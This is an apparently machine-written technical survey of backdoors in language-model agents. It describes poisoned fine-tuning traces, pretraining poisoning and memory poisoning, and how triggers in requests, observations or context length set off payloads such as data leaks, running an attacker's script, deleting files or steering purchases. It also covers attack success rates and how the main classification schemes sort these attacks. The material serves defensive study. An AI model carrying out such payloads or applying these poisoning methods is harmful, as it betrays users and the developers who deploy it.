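# Backdoors in language-model agents: triggers in requests, observations, reasoning and memory

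## How agents work and how a backdoor gets into one

A backdoor in a machine-learning system is a planted association between a trigger and a payload. The trigger may be a word, an object or a situation, and the payload is behaviour that an attacker chose in advance. The system behaves normally until the trigger appears, then carries out the payload. Some security researchers call a backdoor a trojan.

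The idea comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to sort photographs of US road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added to the training set copies of stop-sign photographs with a small mark pasted on the sign (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) and the label changed to "speed limit". The network classed more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. On unmarked signs, the yellow-square version averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered photographs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classed it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A customer who bought this network and tested it on ordinary photographs would find nothing wrong, because none of them would carry the mark.

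Language models, which generate text by continuing the text they receive, can carry the same kind of association. The best-known example comes from the "Sleeper Agents" experiments of 2024, summarised in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme. The models behaved helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 but inserted security holes into code when it indicated 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

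### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that works on a task through tools such as a browser, a file system or a shop's search page. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual cycle. A system message sets out the agent's role and tools, and the user's request follows. At each step the model writes a thought, which is text about the state of the task, and then an action, which is a tool call with its arguments. The result of the call comes back as an observation. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a stopping condition.

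The model receives the system message, the request and the tool results as one sequence of text. Markers separate these parts, but the model's architecture does not, so a phrase on a web page passes through the same computation as a phrase the user typed. A trigger therefore does not have to be in the request.

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, write the cycle in two formulas:

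```
ta_i ~ π(ta_i | q, ta_<i, o_<i)
o_i = O(ta_i)
```

Here `q` is the user's request, `ta_i` is the combined thought and action of step `i`, and `o_i` is the observation that follows. The subscript `<i` marks everything from steps before `i`. `π` is the trained model's probability distribution over possible next thoughts and actions, and `~` means that the agent samples from it. `O` is the environment, which takes the action and returns an observation. A trace is the full record of the request and every thought, action and observation.

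Suppose a shopping agent receives a request, `q`, for black running sneakers in size 9. At step 1 the model has only `q`. It writes a thought about needing a search and sends the shop a few keywords, and the shop returns a page of results, `o_1`. At step 2 the model conditions on `q`, `ta_1` and `o_1`, picks the product that fits best and opens its page, which comes back as `o_2`. At step 3 it conditions on the request and both earlier steps, finds that the size and colour match, and buys the product, which ends the run.

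Yang and colleagues planted two different backdoors in an agent of this kind, both favouring one brand, Adidas. In one, the trigger was the word "sneakers" in the request, and the agent added the brand name to its search keywords in `ta_1`. In the other, the trigger was the presence of Adidas products in the search results. Here `q` and `ta_1` were normal, and the agent first misbehaved in `ta_2`, where it chose the Adidas product even if another suited the user better. Both backdoors could lead to the same purchase, but their traces differ. Someone who inspected only the request and the first search might catch the first backdoor but could not catch the second.

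### How a poisoned trace teaches an association

Developers usually make an agent by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on examples of the work they want it to do. For agents, these examples are traces, or step-by-step records of tasks being done. People can record traces by hand, but developers increasingly let a strong "teacher" model do the tasks and then train a smaller, cheaper model on the resulting traces.

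Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make each thought and action in the example traces more probable, given the request and the steps before it. In the notation above, it increases the product of `π(ta_i | q, ta_<i, o_<i)` over all the steps of a trace, averaged over the training set. Fine-tuning doesn't check whether a step was good, so the model learns to produce whatever step the trace contains in that context.

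*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a poisoned trace as a normal sequence of observations and actions in which one pair has been replaced. The new pair is a harmless-looking observation that contains the trigger, followed by the attacker's action. The attacker wants the agent to follow a malicious policy when the trigger is in the observation and the normal policy otherwise.

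The clean traces in the training set help the agent learn the backdoor. They show the agent acting properly in similar situations without the trigger, so the trigger best predicts the attacker's action, and training links the two. An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this account. When they widened the trigger from "sneakers" to a range of goods such as shirts and boots, backdoors with triggers in the request fired 68% of the time instead of 100%. They attribute the drop to some clean traces that also mentioned those goods but ended with the purchase of another brand, which weakened the association.

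A small number of poisoned traces can be enough to install a backdoor, and the effect can set in abruptly as that number grows. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 4,000 clean traces of customer-service work from a retail benchmark, plus a varying number of poisoned traces whose payload was to leak the customer's data. The backdoor never fired with 40 poisoned traces, fired in about 1% of tasks with 80, and fired in 97% with 100.

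### Who could tamper

The steps in building an agent give a fair guide to who could plant something in it.

Supplying training traces is the most direct way to plant a backdoor in an agent, because developers buy traces from vendors and download them from public repositories. The supplier does not need access to the model or knowledge of the exact training run. Boisvert and colleagues assume only that the attacker knows what observations look like in the target setting and which actions the environment accepts.

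A supplier of model weights can plant the backdoor before the developer starts. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) considers both victims who use the released weights as they are and victims who first fine-tune them on their own data. In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, the backdoor still fired after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, in more than 90% of airline customer-service tasks and in every web-browsing task. The starting models were heavily poisoned, though, with half of the training data tampered with in one case and a quarter in the other, so the result applies more to a determined supplier of weights than to slight contamination.

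Since October 2026, the list of possible attackers has included people who can only publish text on the web. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. Many of the poisoned documents were ordinary-looking prose, such as a note on a software change, rather than traces. They stated the link between trigger and payload as if it were a fact about the system. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and the payload was a command that fetches and runs a script from the attacker's server. The backdoor hardly showed after the first stage of training because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents work. It emerged when clean fine-tuning taught that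 format. Of the three model sizes tested, the largest, with 4 billion parameters, was the most susceptible.

Someone who controls a web page or a tool can attack an agent at two stages. During data collection, they can mislead a teacher model into recording poisoned traces, which is called environment poisoning. At run time, they can supply the trigger for a backdoor that is already in the agent. Wang and colleagues call this a passive attack because the attacker never touches the agent's input and waits for the agent to reach the page or tool.

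The last route is through the agent's memory and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Many agents store past experience or reference documents and retrieve whatever seems relevant to the current task. Someone who can write to that store can add a record that the agent retrieves only for a certain kind of request. The attacker may not need write permission. Reese and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA that gets malicious records into an agent's memory through ordinary interaction with the agent.

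Developers also take other parts of an agent from people they don't know. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes shared prompt templates and plugins among the ways attackers can get into an agent's supply chain.

The person who plants a backdoor is often not the person who sets it off. In older language-model backdoors, the trigger was typically known only to the attacker, who had to deliver it. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent's trigger can be a common phrase, such as a wish to buy sneakers, so ordinary users activate the backdoor without knowing it. Similarly, the victim's own machine provides the file path that serves as the trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

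Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not then being seen outside laboratories. Their programme had run its detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. They did not take this as a guarantee of safety, and it would be a weak one because a backdoor has little visible effect in normal use.

### Backdoor, prompt injection and jailbreak

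Two other attacks can lead to the same harmful action as a backdoor. In a prompt injection, the attacker writes instructions into text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions and indirect when they are in an email, a document or a web page that the agent fetches. A jailbreak is an attempt, usually by the user, to get prohibited content out of a model despite its safety training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) distinguishes the two by their objectives, since an injection takes over the task and a jailbreak gets around the guardrails. It also notes that the two often combine in practice.

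Unlike a jailbreak or a plain prompt injection, a backdoor is planted beforehand and lies dormant until a condition is met. *Patcher* (2026) explains that jailbreaks work at the time of use and leave the model's parameters unchanged. In a plain prompt injection, the malicious text carries its own instructions, so it would work on an agent nobody had tampered with. A backdoor trigger need not contain any instruction and can be a word like "sneakers", which does nothing to an agent without the backdoor.

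The question also settles some mixed cases. Reese and colleagues describe a backdoor, planted through poisoned human feedback, whose trigger switches off a model's safety training. It has the effect of a jailbreak but is still a backdoor. Poisoned memory also counts, even though the weights are clean, because the attacker plants the record in advance and a matching request later activates it.

Sources disagree on whether backdoor poisoning and indirect prompt injection are separate attacks. The US standards agency NIST lists them separately in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, whereas *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) introduces backdoor attacks on agents as "also referred to as indirect prompt injection attacks". The two are easy to confuse because the same text can serve as either an injection or a backdoor trigger. In one experiment, Boisvert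 and colleagues used the text of a prompt injection as the trigger. Without poisoned fine-tuning, it worked as an injection in 17% of retail tasks and 41% of web tasks. Poisoned fine-tuning raised these rates to 100% and about 92%. Someone who sees only a single bad run cannot tell which attack caused it without the agent's history or an untampered copy to compare with.

### Attack success and normal task success

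Two measures describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of runs with the trigger present in which the payload occurs. Normal task success is the share of tasks without the trigger that the agent completes correctly. An attacker wants both to be high. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents chose the right command name for 67.2% of clean requests, compared with 64.6% for an agent trained without poisoned data, so a capability test would not reveal the backdoor.

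Papers measure normal behaviour in different ways. Boisvert and colleagues count completed tasks. Wang and colleagues use a "follow step ratio", the share of correct steps, excluding those the attacker wanted. Yang and colleagues report both a pass rate and a reward score for how well the purchase fitted the request. On requests that set off the backdoor, their agent still completed most purchases, but the purchases fitted the requests less well.

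A third number, the false trigger rate, is the share of runs without the full trigger in which the payload occurs anyway. Yang and colleagues tested 200 requests that did not mention sneakers, and their backdoored agents bought Adidas in one or two of them. All of those requests were about shoes.

An agent without a backdoor can have an attack success rate (ASR) above zero, because it sometimes does what the attacker wants by chance. In the tests with Adidas products among the search results, Yang and colleagues' untampered agent had an ASR of 9%. Papers also differ on what counts as a success. For a backdoor that steered translation tasks to one particular tool, Yang and colleagues recorded two scores, one for runs that used only that tool and one for runs that called it at least once, since a single call is enough for eavesdropping.

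The number of attempts matters even more. Hu and colleagues report an ASR of 92.7% for their largest model, but this is Pass@32, meaning they ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. They argue that this is the right measure for a deployed agent, which meets the trigger many times. However, it doesn't measure the chance that a single run goes wrong. If every prompt carried the same risk, a chance of about 8% per run would produce that 92.7%.

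## What to record when classifying an agent backdoor

An image classifier takes one input and returns one output. In the road-sign network of Gu and colleagues, the trigger, a yellow square, could only be in the photograph, and the payload could only be the label. Although the square had a position on the sign, it always arrived in the same input and took effect in the same calculation, so a description of that backdoor doesn't need to record a trigger location or time.

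Early language-model backdoors worked on a single prompt, so researchers sorted them by what the trigger looked like. The 2025 survey *Rethinking Reasoning* separates explicit triggers, such as inserted characters or sentences, from implicit ones, such as a writing style or sentence structure.

A backdoor's trigger can arrive at any of several points in an agent's run, and the payload can start immediately or after several normal steps. Two backdoors with the same trigger word and payload may therefore need different checks.

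### Six questions

The first four questions below concern the run itself, and the last two concern what lies behind it.

1. Where does the trigger first appear: in the request, in an observation, in the agent's own reasoning or in its memory?
2. At which step does it appear?
3. At which step does the payload begin?
4. Does the payload change the final answer, the actions on the way to it, or only the reasoning?
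5. Where is the association between trigger and payload: in the model's weights, in example prompts or in memory?
6. Who can place the trigger?

The step numbers follow the agent loop. The request is step 0. Step 1 is the first thought and action, together with the observation that comes back, and later steps follow the same pattern. The payload begins at the first thought or action that serves the attacker's goal. The delay is the difference between the two step numbers:

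```
delay = payload step − trigger step
```

A trigger in the request cannot take effect before step 1. A trigger in the observation of step `i` cannot take effect before step `i+1`, because the agent has already acted in step `i`. The shortest possible delay is 1 in both cases. Only a trigger in the agent's thought can have a delay of 0, because the action in that step comes after the thought. Delay is measured in steps, so a delay of 1 can last a second or several hours, depending on the tool.

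Some triggers don't fit the first two questions well. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses agents whose system prompt records the user's city and IP address, and the trigger is a particular city or range of addresses. This information is neither a request nor an observation, but the agent has it from the start, so the trigger step is 0. The same paper also uses the language of the request and its level of formality as triggers. These are in the request, but a search for a suspicious word would miss them.

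The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) is the length of the context. In one test, the model produced the malicious tool call in about 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and in 37% of those between 500 and 700 tokens. This trigger has no single location, because all the text so far contributes to it, but it does occur at a specific step, when the context reaches the critical length.

A backdoor's delay can also extend beyond a single run. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026), one trigger starts a program that continues across several sessions and stores its progress in the agent's persistent memory. A record of such a backdoor needs the number of sessions as well as steps.

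The fourth question matters because an agent can carry out a payload and still complete the user's task. Wang and colleagues give a training example for BadAgent in which a phrase in the request makes an operating-system agent download and run an untrusted program at step 1. The agent then counts the files in a directory, as the user had asked, and reports the right number. Grading only the final answer would miss the attack. *Kerkoporta* (2026), an attack on coding agents through tool results, separates payloads by their effect on the run they interrupt. In one variant, the agent instead drops the rest of its normal work.

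For the fifth question, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats a backdoor as a property of the whole deployed system. The rule "if trigger, then payload" can be in the model's parameters, in persistent memory, in a retrieved document or in the harness, the software that assembles the model's prompts and runs its tools. In the last three cases the released weights are clean, and someone who tests the model in a plain chat window will not find the backdoor. The example prompts in question 5 are only one part of the deployed system, and someone classifying a backdoor may need to name another part, such as a configuration file.

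The stored rule is easily confused with the trigger. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026) describes attacks that leave a rule in an agent's workspace, such as in a local document or a reusable skill file, where it does harm once later context makes it relevant. The paper calls the workspace state the trigger. In this report, the rule is the association and the later context is the trigger. The distinction matters in practice because a scan of the files may find the rule long before any run contains the trigger.

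The last thing to record is what access the attacker needs to deliver the trigger. In an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into the agent's input. In the passive attack of Wang and colleagues, the trigger was an invisible button on a web page or a product listing in a shop. An attacker who can list a product can place that trigger without access to the agent. Some triggers don't need to be placed at all, such as the city from which a user connects.

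### Three worked cases

Examples from Yang and colleagues show how the numbering works. All three assume that the association is in the fine-tuned weights.

In the first case, the sneakers backdoor, the trigger word is in the request at step 0 and the agent adds "Adidas" to its search terms at step 1, so the delay is one step.

In the second case, Adidas products in the search results trigger the backdoor. These results are the observation at step 1, and the agent selects an Adidas product at step 2, so the delay is again 1.

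In the third case, a user asks an operating-system agent to delete one file in a directory. The agent moves to the directory and lists its contents with two normal commands. At step 3, it decides to delete every file there. The trigger was in the request at step 0, so the delay is 3 steps.

| Case | Trigger location | Trigger step | Payload step | Delay | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sneakers" in the request | Request | 0 | 1 | 1 | First search and final purchase |
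| Brand in the search results | Observation | 1 | 2 | 1 | Choice of product and final purchase |
| Request to delete a file | Request | 0 | 3 | 3 | Third command and final state of the directory |

Trigger location and delay should be recorded separately because neither can be inferred from the other. The two shopping backdoors have the same delay but different trigger locations. The sneakers and file-deletion backdoors both have their trigger in the request but have different delays, and a monitor that stops watching after the first action would miss the deletion.

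The file-deletion case also assumes that the request alone is the trigger and that the two commands only bring the agent to the right place. If the payload also required something in the directory listing, such as a certain file name, the trigger would be complete only at step 2 and the delay would be 1. A tester could check this by repeating the request with different directories. When a trigger has several parts, it is safest to record the step at which each part appears and count the delay from the last one.

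Yang and colleagues' formulas include part of this timing. In them, `j` is the number of normal steps before the payload, which begins at step `j+1`. If the trigger is in the request, `j` can be 0, as with the sneakers, or larger, as with the file deletion. If the trigger is in an observation, `j` is at least 1, because the agent has to act once before the environment can return anything.

### The precedent in reinforcement learning

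Before language-model agents existed, researchers were already building backdoors with triggers that appear at a particular place and time. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. It chooses an action in each of a sequence of states, so an attacker can put a trigger in only some of those states.

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, backdoored agents that play Atari games. The trigger was a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the top left corner of the screen, which they stamped on game states at regular intervals during training. When the patch was present, they gave the agent a reward of +1 for taking the action they wanted and −1 for any other. Stamping 20,000 of 80 million states could be enough for these targeted attacks. The trained agents took the attacker's action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was visible.

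The same work introduced an early measure of timing called time to failure. The researchers showed the patch in every state from a random moment in a game onward and counted the states until the agent lost a life. In Breakout, backdoored agents lasted 20 to 26 states on average, while a normal agent under the same conditions lasted 723. Twenty states is roughly the time between two hits of the ball, so the backdoored agents tended to fail at about the next hit.

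Time to failure differs from delay. The payload in these games is a wrong action, which can begin as soon as the patch appears, while time to failure measures how long the trigger has to stay before serious harm follows. A record for a language-model agent may need the same distinction. If an agent sends a password to an attacker at step 4, its payload begins at that step, even if the attacker uses the password a week later.

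Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, described a backdoor that stays active after its trigger disappears. Their agent crossed a grid full of holes, could see only the squares around it, and used a recurrent network to remember earlier observations. A coloured patch appeared at time step 12 and then vanished. From that point the agent headed for the attacker's destination instead of the user's. Classifiers with the backdoors known at the time returned to normal behaviour as soon as the trigger disappeared.

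Yang, Iyer and colleagues also pointed out that an agent's behaviour need not change as soon as the trigger appears. They compared this gap, which the delay measures, to the incubation period of a virus, and suggested that an agent might change only when it reached a critical decision. In the grid run, the agent switched to the attacker's policy right after step 12, so the run is evidence of a lasting change after a brief trigger rather than of a delay.

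A trigger can also be another player's action. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, trained agents for two-player games such as sumo wrestling and a race to a finish line. The opponent could change what the victim agent saw only through its own behavior. The researchers compare this to a driver, who can change what another car's camera sees by driving past but cannot make a landmark disappear. The trigger was the opponent standing still for a short time, which reduced the victim's winning rate by 17–37%, depending on the game.

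In that attack, the payload had to finish before the trigger faded from the victim's recurrent memory, which reached back hundreds of steps at most. Wang, Javed and colleagues therefore trained the hidden policy to lose as quickly as possible, and it lost in 12.2% to 51.3% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing. A language-model agent of the kind Yang and colleagues describe conditions each new step on the whole trace. The trigger therefore remains in the agent's input for as long as the trace fits in its context, so a long delay is less of a problem for the attacker.

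A trigger can also span several steps. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used a pattern over a sequence of observations and let the attacker control how long the payload lasted. On a job-scheduling task in cloud computing, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on average. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) continues this line of work with backdoors that activate after an opponent makes a particular sequence of moves. The delay is best counted from the step that completes the pattern, as with a trigger in several parts.

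These precedents cover the questions of where and when, and *BACKDOORL* also covers who can place the trigger. They are less useful for the fourth question, what the payload changes. Yang and colleagues (2024) observed that attacks on reinforcement-learning agents aim to alter the final reward. The fourth question is necessary because a language-model agent's final answer can stay correct while the actions before it go wrong.

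### How published schemes sort agent backdoors

Papers classify BadAgent in different ways. BadAgent itself describes an active attack and a passive one. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) lists it under explicit triggers, with separate categories for triggers that build up over time and for manipulated reasoning. Other reviews put it under planning, or under backdoors in general. These labels are compatible because each describes a different aspect of the attack, but they can mislead a reader who takes a label for one aspect as describing another.

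Yang and colleagues' 2024 scheme has more than once led people to confuse where a backdoor's trigger is with where its harm occurs. The scheme first divides backdoors by whether the final output changes. If it does, the backdoor is a "Query-Attack" when the trigger is in the request and an "Observation-Attack" when the trigger is in something the environment returns. If the final output stays the same, the backdoor is a "Thought-Attack", a name that describes where the harm occurs but doesn't specify where the trigger is. In their example of a Thought-Attack, the agent translates correctly but always uses one particular translation tool, and the trigger is the translation task itself.

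Later works have nevertheless treated the three names as three trigger locations. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) credits Yang and colleagues with "query-, observation-, and thought-level triggers". *The Dark Side of LLMs* lists the three attacks side by side and omits the difference in outcome that separates them. A defender who relied on these summaries might search an agent's thoughts for a trigger that is in the request.

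The scheme also has no separate name for some combinations of trigger location and effect. Suppose a trigger on a web page makes an agent leak a customer's address, and the agent then completes the customer's order correctly. The trigger is in an observation, but because the final output is unchanged, the backdoor is classified as a Thought-Attack, a label that doesn't record where the trigger was. The label also omits the trigger location in BadAgent's operating-system example, where the trigger is in the request.

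BadAgent divides attacks into active and passive, and each label combines where the trigger appears with whether the attacker has access to the agent. This works for the cases that Wang and colleagues tested, but it fits the sneakers backdoor poorly. That backdoor's trigger is in the user's input, as in an active attack, but the attacker does not type it and may have no access to the agent. The labels also don't indicate when the payload begins.

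Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, sort attacks by the component they target. Direct prompt injection targets the user's request, indirect prompt injection targets observations, and memory poisoning targets memory retrieval. The fourth category is a backdoor of their own design, the Plan-of-Thought backdoor, which targets the system prompt. The attacker adds worked examples to that prompt, and these teach the model to insert an extra step into its plan whenever a request contains the trigger. No training is involved. Their two goals, one for clean requests and one for triggered requests, show where the parts are:

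```
clean:      Agent(LLM(p_sys ⊕ X, q,     O, T + T_e)) = a_b
triggered:  Agent(LLM(p_sys ⊕ X, q ⊕ δ, O, T + T_e)) = a_m
```

Here `p_sys` is the original system prompt, `X` is the set of poisoned examples, and `⊕` joins pieces of text. `q` is the request, `δ` is the trigger, `O` is the set of observations, and `T + T_e` is the list of tools including the attacker's. `a_b` is the normal action and `a_m` is the malicious one. Both lines include the poisoned examples, and their inputs differ only in `δ`, which is in the request.

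So the association is in the system prompt and the trigger is in the request, but the category mentions only the system prompt. Of the defences that Zhang and colleagues pair with this attack, one rewords the request to try to break up the trigger, and another shuffles the steps of the worked examples, which interferes with the association. A defender who had recorded only the targeted component would have little reason to try rewording the request.

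*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into planning, memory and tool use, and includes a table that places each of seven known attacks under one of the three. BadAgent is under planning, although the triggers for its passive version are in web pages and shop listings, which reach the agent through tools. Because each attack gets only one tick, the table cannot show that a method covers two locations.

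Triggers in the request are even harder to classify. The formal definition by Feng and colleagues places the trigger in the plan, the retrieved memory or the tool's output, and has no separate category for the request. BadChain, another of the seven attacks, is also classified under planning. According to *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, BadChain's trigger is in the prompt and leads to a malicious reasoning step. The planning label therefore records where BadChain takes effect, but not where a filter could first detect the trigger.

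The scheme has a column for persistence, with values such as "short-term" and "long-term", which records how long an influence lasts but not when the payload begins. However, the software behind the scheme logs the plan, retrieved memory and tool output at every step, so a researcher could use the logs to find the step where the trigger appears and the step where the payload begins.

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts threats by source, and its overview puts backdoors and poisoning in one family of external threats. A defender can learn from this grouping that an outsider started the attack, but by the time the agent runs, the association between trigger and behavior may already be in the model's weights.

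*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources that catalogues 284 attacks on agents, is the closest match to the six questions. It assigns each attack one main class based on its mechanism. Separate fields record how the malicious content reached the system, where the attacker inserted it and what condition activates it. An entry can therefore show that an attack's association is in a skill file but its activation happens at a later tool call.

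For backdoors, though, the activation field carries almost no information, because all 19 attacks in the review's backdoor class have the same entry, "trigger match". The reviewers acknowledge that this partly follows from how they defined the class. The sneakers, the search results and the file deletion would all get this entry too. The scheme also puts poisoned memory in a separate class, where 31 of 34 attacks activate when the agent retrieves or recalls the content. Some of those attacks are backdoors by the definition used here, so 19 undercounts the backdoors in the reviewed literature.

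The table compares the main schemes by the questions their categories or fields answer.

| Scheme | Trigger location | Timing | What the payload changes | Where the association is | Who can place the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (2024) | Only when the final output changes | Payload step in the formulas | Yes | No | No |
| BadAgent | Input or environment | No | No | No | Yes |
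| Agent Security Bench | Mixed with the targeted component | No | No | For poisoned prompts and memory | No |
| BackdoorAgent | Plan, memory or tool output | In the logs only | No | Partly | No |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Only "trigger match" for backdoors | No step numbers | Partly, as objective and impact | Yes, as insertion point | Partly, as attacker access |

Assigning a single class is difficult even for people with a shared codebook. In a review by Truong-Le and colleagues, two coders working independently chose the same main class for 79% of the 159 attack records that could be compared. They also disagreed about what counted as a separate attack, and only 164 of 367 identifiers appeared in both sets. Recording separate fields does not remove such disagreements, and agreement on some of the review's other fields was lower. Step numbers, however, can be checked by two people with the same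 trace and counting rule.

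## Triggers in the user's request

The request is the oldest place for a trigger, because early language models received little other input. The trigger's position is also easiest to record here, since it always appears at step 0. Attacks still differ in how long the agent behaves normally before the payload begins and in who types the trigger.

### What the poisoned traces teach

Yang and colleagues express the attacker's goal as a quantity that fine-tuning should make as large as possible. Slightly shortened, it is:

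```
E [ Π(i = 1 to j) π(ta_i | q*, h_i)  ×  Π(i = j+1 to N) π(ta*_i | q*, h_i) ]
```

Here `q*` is a request that contains the trigger, and `h_i` is everything that happened in the run before step `i`. `ta_i` is a normal thought and action, `ta*_i` is a malicious one, and `N` is the last step. `Π` multiplies the probabilities of the steps, and `E` averages the result over the poisoned traces. The payload begins at step `j+1`, so the delay is also `j+1`.

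When `j` is 0, the first product drops out and the agent misbehaves in its first thought, as with the sneakers backdoor. When `j` is larger, as in the file-deletion example, the agent has to learn to act normally for `j` steps even though the trigger is already in its input. The request stays the same throughout the run, so the agent can only use the history `h_i` to determine when to start misbehaving.

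Observations are part of `h_i` but have no factor of their own, because they come from the environment and the agent does not learn to produce them. They can still change once the payload has begun. For example, a search for Adidas sneakers returns different products from a search for sneakers.

Yang and colleagues tested request triggers only with `j` = 0. The file deletion is an illustration, with no measured success rate. The other agent experiments in this section also start the payload at step 1, so none of them tests how reliably an agent can delay a payload.

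### The sneakers experiment

The 2024 experiment used Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model that Meta had released in 2023. The clean training data consisted of 1,866 traces from six kinds of task, including household chores in a text game, database queries and web shopping, which accounted for 351 traces. Yang and colleagues added between 5 and 50 poisoned shopping traces and tested each resulting agent on 100 requests for sneakers. As a control, they trained an agent with 50 extra clean traces for the same requests as the poisoned ones.

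| Extra traces | Poisoned share of shopping traces | ASR | Requests completed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 86% | 65.4 |
| 50 clean | 0% | 0% | 84% | 61.8 |
| 5 poisoned | 1.4% | 37% | 81% | 49.7 |
| 10 poisoned | 2.8% | 51% | 91% | 64.2 |
| 20 poisoned | 5.4% | 73% | 89% | 56.9 |
| 30 poisoned | 7.9% | 83% | 79% | 46.6 |
| 40 poisoned | 10.2% | 100% | 90% | 56.5 |
| 50 poisoned | 12.5% | 100% | 94% | 48.3 |

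Five poisoned traces, 0.3% of the whole training set, made the backdoor fire in more than a third of runs. The attack success rate then rose gradually, whereas Boisvert and colleagues saw it jump from 1% to 97% in customer-service agents. With only 100 test requests, a perfect score is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

Adding unrelated data barely weakened the backdoor. Yang and colleagues mixed in about 3,800 general conversations, which reduced the 50 poisoned traces to 0.9% of all training data but left their share of the shopping traces at 12.5%. The attack success rate was still 99%. This suggests that an attacker who supplies the traces for one task can plant a backdoor largely regardless of what else the developer trains on.

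The backdoored agents kept completing requests while their purchases got worse. With 50 poisoned traces, the agent completed 94% of the sneaker requests, more than either clean agent, but its reward was 48.3, compared with 61.8 for the control. Yang and colleagues give two reasons for low rewards. If no Adidas sneaker had the right colour or size, the agent could click back and forth between products until it ran out of steps. When it did buy something, the best match among Adidas sneakers was often worse than the best match in the whole shop.

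The second reason seems to have mattered more, because only 6 of the 100 runs ended unfinished. If an unfinished run scores zero, the average reward per completed request fell from about 74 for the control to about 51, although a developer who monitored only the number of completed orders would have seen an improvement. The decline was uneven, and the agent with 10 poisoned traces scored 64.2 even though its backdoor fired in half the runs, so any single row of the table is weak evidence.

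### Side effects on other tasks

Yang and colleagues conclude that a request trigger is easy to plant but can disturb the agent's other work. In their explanation, the poisoned traces change the agent's first thought on the targeted requests, which can also affect how it starts other tasks.

Their results support this only weakly. With 50 poisoned traces, the backdoored agent succeeded on 82% of household tasks, compared with 86% for the clean agent without extra data, but the control agent succeeded on only 80%. On knowledge-graph questions, the score fell from 18.0 to 12.2 for the backdoored agent and to 14.2 for the control, so most of the drop also occurred without the backdoor. The drop is clearer on database tasks, where both clean agents scored 28% and the backdoored one scored 23.7%. On shopping requests that didn't mention sneakers, the backdoored agent's reward was between those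 of the two clean agents.

Later work found much larger side effects in some cases. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, six training configurations produced agents with 100% ASR that completed at most 8% of their normal tasks, compared with 50–69% for the original model. Anyone who tried such an agent would see that it was broken, but an attacker who measured only the ASR might not. Other training configurations kept normal performance close to the original model's.

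Attackers can also repair a backdoor's side effects. *Kerkoporta*, whose triggers are in tool results, found that poisoned fine-tuning lowered an agent's coding performance. A short round of reinforcement learning then recovered most or all of the loss without removing the backdoor, and some of the finished models beat the clean one on standard benchmarks. Good performance is therefore not evidence that a model is clean, although poor performance may expose an attacker who skips this repair.

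### BadAgent's active attack

Wang and colleagues, also in 2024, tested an active attack, in which the attacker types the trigger into the request. They fine-tuned three models of 6 to 13 billion parameters on operating-system tasks, with half of the training data poisoned. They used AdaLoRA and QLoRA, which both train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. When the request contained the trigger, the agents carried out the payload in 85–90% of runs after AdaLoRA and in 95–100% after QLoRA, and they never did so without it.

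On requests without a trigger, the backdoored agents also did about as well as the untampered models, taking 61–72% of the correct steps compared with 67–71%.

The choice of fine-tuning method made a larger difference when less of the data was poisoned. For one of the three models, Wang and colleagues report a setting labelled 20%, in which the attack success rate was 35% with AdaLoRA and 100% with QLoRA. The label is unclear. It may mean 20% of the backdoor data rather than 20% of all the training data, because the row labelled 100% repeats the results of the main experiment, in which half the data was poisoned. In either case, the number of poisoned examples is not enough to predict whether a backdoor will work.

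### Rare strings and ordinary words

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces older work on language backdoors to text classifiers that gave a wrong label when the input contained certain rare tokens. Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, give the example of a sentiment classifier that responds to the string "xyz123". They also describe triggers in which look-alike Unicode characters replace some letters in a sentence. Hardly anyone would type either trigger by accident, so the attacker has to type it or get someone else to paste it in.

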